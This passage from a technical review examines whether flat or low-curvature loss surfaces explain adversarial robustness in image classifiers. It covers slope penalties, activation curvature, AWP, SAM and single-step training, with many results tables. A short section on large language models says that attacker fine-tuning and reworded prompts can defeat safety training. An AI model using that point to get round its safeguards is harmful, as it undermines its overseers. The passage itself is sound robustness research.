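| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training has higher accuracy under the weak attack, and LLR has higher accuracy under the very strong one. From the weakest attack to the strongest, adversarial training loses 8.0 points and LLR loses only 3.1. Qin and colleagues attribute LLR's stability to its more linear loss, which lets even a weak attack find nearly the best perturbation. TRADES has no linearity penalty and loses even less, 2.2 points, so the penalty is not the only way to get this stability. LLR's best CIFAR-10 result, 52.81% on a deeper network, is only 0.2 points above that of a published TRADES network under the same attack.

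Under the strong attack on ImageNet at 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy and adversarial training kept 39.7%. Most of this lead depended on the slope penalty, since LLR scored 41.3% without it. At 16/255, LLR scored 6.1% and adversarial training 6.3%, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower. A straight-line approximation has to hold over four times the distance at that budget, though Qin and colleagues also suspect that perturbations of this size are perceptible.

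In one experiment, they trained networks with only the linearity penalty and very short searches. With a one-step search, the published plot around a photograph of a deer looked smooth and clean accuracy was 93.03%, but robust accuracy was only 1.6%. With two steps, robust accuracy was 44.5%. The bound ℓ(x + δ) ≤ 2ℓ(x) + 2γ implies that an image with a loss of 0.1 can be vulnerable only if γ is at least 0.25, so the one-step network's loss surface must bend somewhere within the budget around most of these images. A plot can still look smooth if the bend is gentle or lies outside the plotted plane.

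### The current leaderboard

These results were among the best in 2019 but are far from the best now. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack and invites adaptive attacks from outsiders as a further check. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 and takes its adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson's group first on CIFAR-10 and a Swin-L transformer from Xu's group first on ImageNet.

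*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al.) reports 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous best. The gain came from scaling up adversarial training and choosing the model size, data size and synthetic image quality that made the best use of the available computation. The paper's scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. The current record did not need an explicit curvature penalty. But its lead over LLR's 52.81% does not measure the value of a linearity penalty, because the newer networks are much larger and learn from far more images.

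### Penalising slope alone

If curvature were the main cause of vulnerability, a penalty on slope alone should achieve little. Earlier attempts on large data sets seemed to confirm this. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got a different result on ImageNet with a Swin-B transformer. To the ordinary loss they added a multiple of ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, the amount by which FGSM would raise the loss if it were linear. Training used only clean images. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

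| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Slope penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial (3 steps) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the slope penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training and reached 92% of its robust accuracy at the largest budget. The result also held under further attacks. Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient attacks raised their success rate by 0.02 points, and perturbations made on the adversarially trained network were less effective against the slope-penalized network than those made on the slope-penalized network itself.

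Whether the slope penalty worked depended on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with ReLU units to a version with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. With the slope penalty, the ReLU network reached 6.82% robust accuracy and the GELU network 30.00%. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also fell to 16.94%. With adversarial training, the two networks' robust accuracies were almost equal, at 31.60% and 32.64%. The input gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The derivative used in training does not include these jumps, so an update meant to shrink the gradient may not do so. Some earlier slope penalties may therefore have failed because of poor optimisation, in which case their results are weak evidence about whether a small slope helps.

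### Why the penalties cannot isolate curvature

The slope penalty did not leave curvature alone. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured both at clean ImageNet images, taking the size of the largest Hessian eigenvalue as the curvature:

| Training | Average slope | Average curvature | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | 0.0% |
| Slope penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 51.6% |
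| Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 | 56.1% |

These averages hide a very large spread between images, but a penalty on slope clearly lowered curvature as much as adversarial training did. The reverse should happen as well, because cross-entropy loss cannot be negative. Suppose that the curvature is at most K throughout the region around an image and that the slope there is ‖g‖. A step of length ‖g‖/K against the gradient lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2K). The loss cannot fall below zero, so

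‖g‖² ≤ 2K·ℓ(x)

For an image with a loss of 0.1, cutting the curvature bound K from 200 to 2 lowers the largest possible slope from 6.3 to 0.63. Experiments therefore often cannot lower curvature over a whole region while holding the slope fixed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted curvature and robust accuracy during CURE training, but not slope, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from lower curvature and how much from a lower slope.

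The penalties can also change the network's confidence. Smaller logits may account for some of the drop in curvature, but they alone could not have raised robust accuracy from 0% to 36.3%. Clean accuracy also falls, by 13.7 points for CURE on ResNet-18 and by 6.4 points for the slope penalty on Swin-B, so the functions these networks learn differ from the original ones in more than smoothness.

A penalty that does not directly target the slope or curvature of the loss can also make a network robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B so that the gradients of its class scores lined up with the edges in the image. This constrains the gradients' direction but not their size, yet the network reached 35.02% robust accuracy. The slope or curvature of its loss may have fallen as a side effect, but a penalty's success still does not show that the penalised quantity caused the robustness.

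Measurements away from the clean image help explain why slope penalties still fall short of adversarial training. At the image, the slope-penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B networks have nearly the same slope and curvature, although their robust accuracy differs by 4.5 points. But along the path of a 5-step PGD attack, the curvature of the slope-penalised network rises sharply just beyond the image, and its slope and loss then grow faster than those of the adversarially trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the slope-penalised network overfits to the clean images, where the penalty applies. The 2019 results also fit this explanation. LLR, which searches the whole budget, did better than CURE, which checks one point along one direction. However, the more of the attacker's region a penalty covers, the more it resembles adversarial training.

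### Activation functions that bend more or less

Changing the activation function is a less direct way to alter curvature. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with smooth approximations during adversarial training and reported higher robustness without reducing accuracy or adding computation.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and the function x · sigmoid(βx). Its largest second derivative is β/2, and it approaches ReLU as β grows. These are robust accuracies at the end of adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255:

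| β | Largest second derivative | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% |

Lower curvature shrank the gap in robustness between training and test images from 38.6 points to 1.8, the effect named in the paper's title. The gap shrank because robustness fell on both, but more on the training images.

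The same paper compared four other smooth activation functions and found that those with higher curvature produced networks whose input Hessians had larger top eigenvalues. Robust accuracy did not follow this order. LiSHT, the most sharply curved of the four, reached 50.31% at its best point in training, compared with 49.41% for SiLU, the least curved. By the end of training, LiSHT had lost 3.1 points to robust overfitting and SiLU only 0.5, which put SiLU ahead. Low activation curvature therefore helped mainly by preserving robustness over a long training run, which stopping early could also do.

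*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, from March 2026, extended the range of maximum second derivatives tested to 50. The best values were between 4 and 10 on two architectures and with three kinds of adversarial training, a range that includes Singla and colleagues' best value of 5. The paper used three families of activation functions, which had nearly the same robust accuracy at each value up to about 15. With the maximum second derivative set to 7, a ResNet-18 reached 54.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 51.37% for ReLU.

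The largest second derivative is a weaker guide to the score outside those families. GELU and ELU have similar values, 0.8 and 1.0, but scored 51.69% and 43.11%. ReLU, whose value is infinite, beat Swish, whose value is 0.5, by 3.3 points. Each setting had only one training run.

The paper's explanation for the lower end of the range, that nearly linear units reduce the network's expressive power, is incomplete because the weights can compensate for the activation. The function x · sigmoid(10x) equals one tenth of the β = 1 function applied to 10x, so a network with β = 10 computes exactly the same function as one with β = 1 whose units have ten times larger incoming weights and biases and ten times smaller outgoing weights. The choice of β therefore affects training but doesn't change which functions the network can represent. The paper attributes the upper end to a sharper loss, but it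 measured sharpness in weight space, in networks without adversarial training, which leaves open whether curvature in input space has anything to do with the result.

Less curvature is therefore not always better. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same scores has a loss surface with no slope or curvature in input space, but it classifies only one in ten CIFAR-10 images correctly.

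### Testing a flatter plot against its own attack results

The loss function that You and Lee proposed in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* allows a direct test of the step from a flatter plot to greater robustness, because the paper reports both. Let f be the vector of logits and Δ the change in f when the input changes by δ. The loss after the change is at most

ℓ(f) + Δ·∇ℓ(f) + ¼‖Δ‖²

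where the gradient is now with respect to the logits. The coefficient ¼ is half of ½, an upper limit on the curvature of cross-entropy as a function of the logits. This limit holds for every network, so the bound does not need the assumption that the loss is quadratic in the input.

For example, take two classes with logits (2, 0), where the first is correct and the loss is 0.13. If a perturbation changes the logits to (1, 1), the loss rises to 0.69, while the bound gives 0.13 + 0.24 + 0.50 = 0.87. Minimising the bound instead of the loss penalises changes to the logits under attack more heavily. You and Lee replaced the usual loss with the bound in nine existing methods of adversarial training, eight of which use quick one-step attacks.

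They plotted the surface around one image for a method called FGSM-CKPT. It was much flatter with the new loss, and they inferred that the network would be more robust, even to attacks it had not met in training. The average top eigenvalue of the input Hessian over 1,000 images was also generally smaller across the methods. These are some of the AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the new loss was used throughout training:

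| Method | Robust, usual loss | Robust, new loss | Clean, usual loss | Clean, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-CKPT | 37.22% | 41.53% | 90.02% | 87.63% |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% | 81.21% | 80.76% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 48.33% | 49.91% | 81.53% | 80.24% |
| FGSM-UAP | 47.75% | 47.76% | 81.62% | 79.70% |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.41% | 48.35% | 81.48% | 80.45% |
| FGSM-RS | 43.34% | 38.48% | 84.32% | 71.13% |

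The inference was right for the method in the plot. Robust accuracy rose by more than a point in six of the nine methods, hardly changed in two (FGSM-UAP and FGSM-PGI) and fell by 4.9 points in one (FGSM-RS). Accuracy under PGD, a weaker test, rose by up to about a point for FGSM-UAP and FGSM-PGI, so they would have looked like successes on that test alone. You and Lee attribute the failure of FGSM-RS to its poor training examples, because smoothing the loss around a misleading perturbation does not help at the perturbations that matter. A similar failure occurred on CIFAR-100 with a larger network, where a version that gradually returns to the usual loss lowered the robust accuracy of ELLE-A from 22.92% to 18.64%.

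The flatter plot is also weak evidence of how a network's robustness ranks against that of others. FGSM-CKPT with the new loss was still 3.6 points less robust than N-FGSM with the usual one. The new loss directly penalises changes in the logits on adversarial examples, so it could both raise robustness and flatten the surface without the flatness causing the improvement.

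## Measurements and training experiments on flat weights

An attacker changes the image and leaves the weights alone, so flatness in weight space can affect robustness only indirectly. Researchers have nevertheless made three claims about it, which are easy to confuse:

- A network is more robust if its clean loss is flat in weight space.
- An adversarially trained network keeps more of its robustness on new images if its robust loss is flat in weight space.
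- Training a network to have flat weights makes it more robust.

A correlation among adversarially trained networks can support the claim about new images without supporting either of the others.

### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, a network's robust loss keeps falling on training images while it rises on test images. This overfitting usually starts soon after the first learning-rate cut. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, after 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. Its robust accuracy on test images had peaked at pass 103. On clean images, the gap between training and test accuracy is normally below 10 points.

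Stutz and colleagues saw the same pattern in their baseline network. Its robust loss on test images ended at 3.91, above the 2.3 of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability, because under attack it often gave a wrong class very high probability. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.2% at the end of training. Early stopping, which keeps the weights from when robustness on held-out images is highest, would have given 45.4%.

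Flat minima could help because the loss surfaces for training and test images are similar but not identical. If the test surface is the training surface shifted by 0.1 along one weight, the test loss at the training minimum is ½ · k · 0.1² above its minimum, where k is the curvature. This gap is 0.5 for a curvature of 100 and 0.01 for a curvature of 2.

### Two measures of flatness

To test this idea, Stutz and colleagues measured how much the robust loss rises when the weights change. Let R(θ) be the robust loss of a network with weights θ, with new adversarial examples for every θ. Their average-case measure is

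average over random v of R(θ + v) − R(θ)

and their worst-case measure is

max over v of R(θ + v) − R(θ)

Both limit the change in each layer l to a fraction ξ of the size of that layer's weights:

‖vₗ‖ ≤ ξ‖θₗ‖

Low values mean a flat surface. Because the limit is relative, rescaling a layer hardly affects either measure. When Stutz and colleagues halved or doubled the weights of the convolutional layers, the average-case value stayed between 1.21 and 1.36, while the largest Hessian eigenvalue ranged from 505 to 7,936.

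For the average case, they set ξ to 0.5, which allows changes of up to half of each layer's size, and drew 10 random weight changes, attacking the images again after each one. For the worst case, they searched for the most harmful weights and images together, with ξ well below 1%. The random changes raised the baseline's robust loss by 1.2, while the much smaller worst-case changes raised it by 6.5.

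Their full results cover 74 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods and settings. These are the correlations with robust loss on test images:

| Flatness measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Robust loss, random weight changes | 0.85 |
| Robust loss, worst-case weight changes | 0.54 |
| Clean loss, random weight changes | 0.27 |

Squaring these figures shows that the average-case measure accounts for 72% of the variation between networks, the worst-case measure for 29% and the clean loss for 7%. The clean loss is therefore a poor guide to robustness, even among adversarially trained networks. The worst-case measure may do worse than the average-case one partly because it is less stable. Retraining the same baseline changed its value from 6.5 to 5.1.

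Within a single training run, the robust loss surface also became sharper as the model overfit and its test loss rose. Early stopping consistently picked flatter weights.

### Why flatter networks are not always more robust

The correlation of 0.85 is with robust loss, and robust accuracy follows flatness less closely. Once the robust loss is above about 2.3, lowering it mostly makes wrong answers less confident without correcting them. Robust accuracy on test images also equals robust accuracy on training images minus the gap between the two. Flatness goes with a small gap, but a network can have a small gap because it never learned to resist attacks on its training images. Some of Stutz and colleagues' networks illustrate this, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training:

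| Training | Average-case value (lower is flatter) | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (baseline) | 1.21 | 89.3% | 37.2% |
| Constant learning rate | 0.44 | 62.2% | 37.1% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 53.9% | 41.4% |
| Batches of 8 images | 1.55 | 68.6% | 41.8% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 84.2% | 43.3% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 56.8% | 51.1% |

Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat minima, produced the flattest network in the table but not the most robust one. The constant learning rate produced a network that was much flatter than the baseline but no more robust. Batches of 8 images produced a sharper network that was 4.6 points more robust. The accuracies were measured on 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

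Stutz and colleagues also measured eight networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, which were trained with early stopping. As a group, these were flatter and more robust than their own networks, which they took as confirmation that flatness goes with robustness. Among the eight, however, the flatter networks tended to have higher robust loss. The correlation between the average-case measure and robust loss, calculated from their published figures, is −0.84. The least flat network had the lowest robust loss and the highest robust accuracy, 59.2%.

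Eight networks with different architectures and training methods are too few to establish the opposite rule. But they suggest that much of the 0.85 reflects how badly each network had overfitted, which matters less once early stopping has removed most of the overfitting. Low confidence can also make a network's loss surface flat without making the network especially robust, and a limit relative to the size of each layer does not correct for this. The flattest of the eight classified 85% of clean images correctly but had an average clean loss of 1.84, so it must have given the correct class a low probability even when it was right.

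### Adversarial training can make the surface sharper

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training sharpened the loss surface in weight space, although they had expected it to flatten the surface. They trained a ResNet-32 on clean CIFAR-10 images, made one adversarial example for each training image, and fine-tuned the network for 200 passes over the clean and adversarial images together. They did this separately for FGSM, PGD and stAdv, an attack that shifts pixels to new positions instead of changing their values. In filter-normalised plots, the original network had the smoothest surface. The network fine-tuned on FGSM examples had the sharpest, followed by the PGD and stAdv networks.

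The smoothest network was the least robust, with 0.0% accuracy under PGD. Among the three fine-tuned networks, however, smoother networks were more robust, as Stutz and colleagues found. Accuracy under PGD was 12.1% for the sharpest, 51.2% for the next and 53.0% for the smoothest. Comparing adversarially trained networks with each other can thus give the opposite answer to comparing them with an ordinary network.

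Prabhu and colleagues also trained on the same adversarial examples 200 times, whereas standard adversarial training makes new ones at every step. A network can memorise examples it sees that often, as Prabhu and colleagues note. They also acknowledge that fine-tuning may lead to a different surface from training from scratch. Wu and colleagues add that the plots reused fixed adversarial examples, a mistake they also found in Yu and colleagues' work. The evidence is visual, so it is hard to say how much these problems matter.

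Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that networks trained with larger perturbation budgets ended in sharper minima of the robust loss. They attribute this to a loss surface with more curvature and more scattered gradients, which is harder to optimise.

A linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, shows why. An attacker with budget ε can reduce its margin from y(w·x) to

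y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

As a weight passes through zero, the slope of the last term jumps by 2ε. The robust loss therefore has kinks that the clean loss lacks, and a larger budget ε makes them sharper. Training with a larger budget may still produce a network that resists larger attacks, so comparing the flatness of networks is informative only if they were trained with the same budget.

These results, along with Yu and colleagues' comparison of the two spaces, give little support to the claim that a flat clean loss in weight space predicts robustness.

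### Adversarial weight perturbation

A correlation cannot show whether flat weights cause robustness to carry over to new images, but training for flatness can test it. Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, adds a second inner maximisation to adversarial training:

min over θ of max over v of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖ in every layer. The attacker of the images chooses a separate δ for each one, while a single weight change v has to raise the average loss of the whole batch. Wu and colleagues arrive at this objective by adding the rise in robust loss, R(θ + v) − R(θ), to the robust loss R(θ) itself. The two R(θ) terms cancel and leave R(θ + v).

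Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack the images with 10 steps of PGD, using the current weights.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and move the weights one step in the direction that raises their average loss. In each layer, the length of the step is γ times the size of the weights, typically 0.5% or 1%.
3. Compute the training gradient at the shifted weights, undo the shift, and apply the gradient to the original weights.

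If the loss is close to linear over such a short step, the shift raises it by γ times the sum over layers of ‖θₗ‖ times the size of that layer's gradient. One-step AWP therefore roughly penalizes the slope of the robust loss in weight space. Taking more steps, or alternating several times between images and weights, helped little more. The default version adds about 8% to training time.

AWP improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack in all five methods that Wu and colleagues tested with Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255:

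| Method | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Pre-training on other images | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| RST (extra unlabelled images) | 59.53% | 60.05% |

MART is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. Clean accuracy rose slightly in three cases and fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points in the other two. These figures come from each network's best point in training, so the gains don't come only from preventing the harm of training for too long.

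Nevertheless, AWP mostly reduces overfitting. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.4% to 54.7% at the end of training. When each run's best checkpoint was compared instead, the gain was only 2.6 points, from 52.8% to 55.4%. Stutz and colleagues found a gain of 8.5 points under AutoAttack at the end of training and 1.0 point with early stopping.

AWP flattened the robust loss. In Stutz and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average-case value from 1.21 to 0.35 and the worst-case value from 6.5 to 2.7. It is less clear whether this flattening caused the gain in robustness. Wu and colleagues also trained networks with random weight changes in place of adversarial ones. In plots along random directions, random changes as large as the weights themselves made the surface about as flat as AWP did with changes of 0.5%. But robustness on test images fell, because the network could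 no longer learn to resist attacks on its training images. AWP has the same problem when γ is too large. With γ at 2%, the surface was flattest and the gap between training and test robustness was smallest, but robustness fell on both sets of images.

The random-change experiment also fits poorly with the theory behind AWP. Wu and colleagues start from a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected test error of a network with random noise in its weights. The flatness term in the bound is the average rise in robust loss under that noise. AWP minimises the worst-case rise, which is at least as large as the average. Training against random noise targets the average directly, but it did not help.

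Stutz and colleagues trained one network using AWP with a maximum weight change of only 0.1%. At the end of training, it was 4.1 points more robust than the baseline but less flat by both measures, with an average-case value of 1.44 and a worst-case value of 13.8. This is a single network, but its improvement must have come from something other than flatness as measured here.

### Flat weights without adversarial examples

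Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, trains for flatness using clean images only:

min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of the average of L(θ + v, x, y)

As in AWP, one gradient step finds the harmful weight change, but the images stay unchanged. SAM was designed to improve clean accuracy. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, reported that it also makes networks more robust. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 10 steps of PGD:

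| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | 92.8% | 87.4% | 79.6% |

SAM does improve robust accuracy at these budgets, but these budgets are far below the usual 8/255. Any attack that changes pixels by at most 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the SAM network's accuracy at 8/255 can't be above 15.6%.

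Wei and colleagues recommend SAM as a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation, for cases where clean accuracy must not fall, but their own CIFAR-10 results weaken the case for it. Adversarial training with a very small Euclidean budget lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points and gave about four times SAM's robust accuracy at 2/255. However, it took about five times as much computation as SAM, because 10-step PGD multiplies the computation of standard training by roughly ten, while SAM doubles it.

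Ten-step PGD is a weak test, but the result held up under AutoAttack. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, used a Euclidean budget of 32/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
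| Adversarial, Euclidean budget 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

If an attacker spreads a Euclidean change of 32/255 evenly over a CIFAR image, each value moves by about 0.6 of a brightness step. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes up to 14 times as large by the Euclidean measure. The paper's headline result, an increase from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, compares SAM with the Adam optimiser. Ordinary SGD reached 11.4%, so SAM's advantage was 14 points over SGD and 22 over Adam.

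The size of the gain also varied. On CIFAR-10 it was 2.4 points for a Wide-ResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer, while on Tiny ImageNet SAM raised robust accuracy from 2.5% to 10.3%. For ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, the paper gives 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another, so the exact effect of that setting is uncertain. SAM also lowered the success rates of two word-substitution attacks on a small language model that classified film reviews, from 22.7% to 17.1% and from 84.1% to 74.5%.

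### How far the duality goes

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by a duality between SAM and adversarial training. They argue that changing a layer's weights alters its output much as changing its input does, so a network that tolerates one change may tolerate the other. Walter and colleagues call this linear argument an oversimplification for whole networks.

Both SAM papers support it with a model that has two kinds of input. One feature is +1 or −1 and matches the correct class with probability p, and small perturbations cannot change its sign. Each of n other features has an average of only η in the direction of the correct class, with a variance of 1, so an attacker can easily reverse their average. For a linear classifier that gives the weak features equal weight, standard training sets the weight of the reliable feature, relative to the total weight of the others, to

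ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2nη)

Adversarial training with budget ε multiplies this by η/(η − ε). If η is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the reliable feature counts for twice as much.

According to the papers, SAM multiplies the ratio by about 1 + ⅔ρ². But the proof by Wei and colleagues mistakenly replaces a factor of exp(−w²/2n) with exp(−w²), where w is the weight of the reliable feature. With the correct factor, SAM multiplies the ratio by only about 1 + ρ²/(3n). For ρ = 0.5 and n = 100 weak features, the increase is 0.08% instead of 17%. SAM still shifts weight towards the reliable feature, but the effect in this model is far too small to explain gains of 14 or 20 points.

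Another possible explanation is that flat weights limit the input slope at the training images, as Ma and Ying's bound implies. A gentler slope should help most against very small perturbations, where SAM's gains appear. Neither SAM paper measures the input slope to test this.

### Flatter weights from data augmentation

Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, can also produce flatter weights. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that this flatness explains why augmentation makes networks more robust to many kinds of change, including adversarial attacks. They show that every small change to an input has a matching change to the weights that gives the same output. The size of the matching change depends on how sensitive the network is to its inputs relative to its weights.

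The weight change that matches an input perturbation can differ from image to image. Flatness in weight space usually means that the average loss changes little when the same weight change applies to all images. An attacker can perturb each image differently, so a model with a flat average loss may still be vulnerable on some of them.

In Yoo and Yoon's experiments, PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other complex pictures, made a CIFAR-10 network flatter on all three of their measures. For one measure, the average-case value fell from 1.01 to 0.37. Accuracy under Euclidean PGD rose from 22.3% to 34.8%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. None of the five augmentations they tested improved ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10.

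On Tiny ImageNet, PixMix and two other augmentations made the weights flatter but lowered the network's accuracy under Euclidean attack by 1.0 to 5.7 points. Yoo and Yoon say their results align closely with the theory. Their description is fair for image corruptions such as noise and blur, where PixMix cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.5% to 10.6%, but not for adversarial attacks.

### Flatness in distributed adversarial training

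Training on several computers is another way to change flatness. The computers can all update one shared model (centralised training), or each can keep its own model and repeatedly average it with its neighbours' models (decentralised training). Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, studied how quickly each method leaves a local minimum of the robust loss. A method that leaves sharp minima quickly is more likely to finish in a flat one.

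Their analysis, which holds the Hessian fixed near the minimum, predicts that decentralised training favours flatter minima if the batches are large and the perturbation budget is small. Their plots for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet matched this prediction. With larger budgets, decentralised training sometimes produced sharper models than centralised training.

For large batches, the decentralised models had higher accuracy under AutoAttack even when they were sharper. Cao and colleagues found that centralised training was worse at minimising the robust loss under strong attacks, which helps explain its lower robustness. As with Entropy-SGD, flatness was of limited use when the network had not learned to resist attacks during training.

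### Basins in large language models

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models can tolerate substantial changes to their weights, and that random changes do less harm as models get larger. A model's performance stays almost the same within a certain distance of its trained weights, a region called a basin, and collapses beyond it. Pre-training creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and later training creates basins for more specific ones such as mathematics, coding and safe behaviour.

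The loss surface is still sharp in the worst directions, and fine-tuning by an attacker, which requires access to the weights, moves them in nearly those directions. A basin in a plot along random directions therefore doesn't show that a model's safety training will survive such fine-tuning.

A hostile prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The paper derives a theoretical link between basin size and tolerance of small input changes, but a hostile prompt can be entirely different from the prompts used to measure the basin. A model may keep refusing a harmful request after random noise is added to its weights, yet comply with a reworded version of the request when its weights are unaltered.

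## Loss plots checked against stronger attacks

The most direct way to test a loss plot as evidence of robustness is to attack the plotted network harder than its designers did. Researchers have done this for several defences. Some had visibly rough loss surfaces, which helped explain why weak attacks had failed on them. Others were easy to fool even though their surfaces looked smooth.

### Single-step training

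FGSM needs only one gradient per image, so training on FGSM examples is much faster than training on PGD examples. But Tramèr and colleagues showed that single-step training can reach a low training loss in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much, or its loss surface may curve near each image so that the one-step attack produces a harmless perturbation.

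A loss that depends on a single pixel value illustrates such a bend. Suppose a is the change to that value in brightness steps, limited to 8 in either direction, and the loss is 0.1 at a = 0. The slope is 0.1 between −0.5 and 0.5, −0.02 above that range and −0.3 below it. The gradient at 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to a = 8, where the loss is 0. At a = −8 the loss is 2.3, far above the 0.69 at which a prediction can become wrong.

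Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of bend in an ImageNet network, Inception v3, that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with a one-step attack. They compared it with an ordinary Inception v3. The error rates are for a budget of 16/256:

| Measurement | Ordinary network | Single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Loss under the one-step attack, as a share of the loss under a multi-step attack | 19% | 7% |
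| Average gradient length | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under the direct one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under one-step examples made on another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The attack failed after single-step training because the gradient pointed in a poor direction. A flat surface can't explain the failure, since the training made the gradient longer. The error rates confirm this. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who borrows perturbations from a different network. The direct attack did much better than borrowed perturbations against the ordinary network, but worse against the network trained with the single-step method.

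Perturbations made on the trained network were also weak against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations made on the ordinary Inception v3. The network had learned to produce weak perturbations, which does not by itself make it resistant to strong ones.

The loss plot showed sharp curvature near the image, consistent with these measurements. Using a second adversarial axis helped, because a random one would probably have missed the direction in which the transferred examples succeeded.

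The curvature near the image suggested a better one-step attack, which leaves the curved area before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(r), where r is random noise

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(x′, y))

In the one-pixel example with α = 2, the random step goes to −2 or 2. The gradient is negative at both points, so the attack then moves 6 units left to −8 or −4, where the loss is 2.3 or 1.1, compared with 0 for FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues found that this attack beat FGSM at the same budget, on networks with and without adversarial training.

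Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from other networks that stay fixed, so the network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations. Networks trained this way were more robust to transferred examples but remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks that use the networks' own gradients, as Vivek and Babu (2020) note in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*.

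### Catastrophic overfitting and GradAlign

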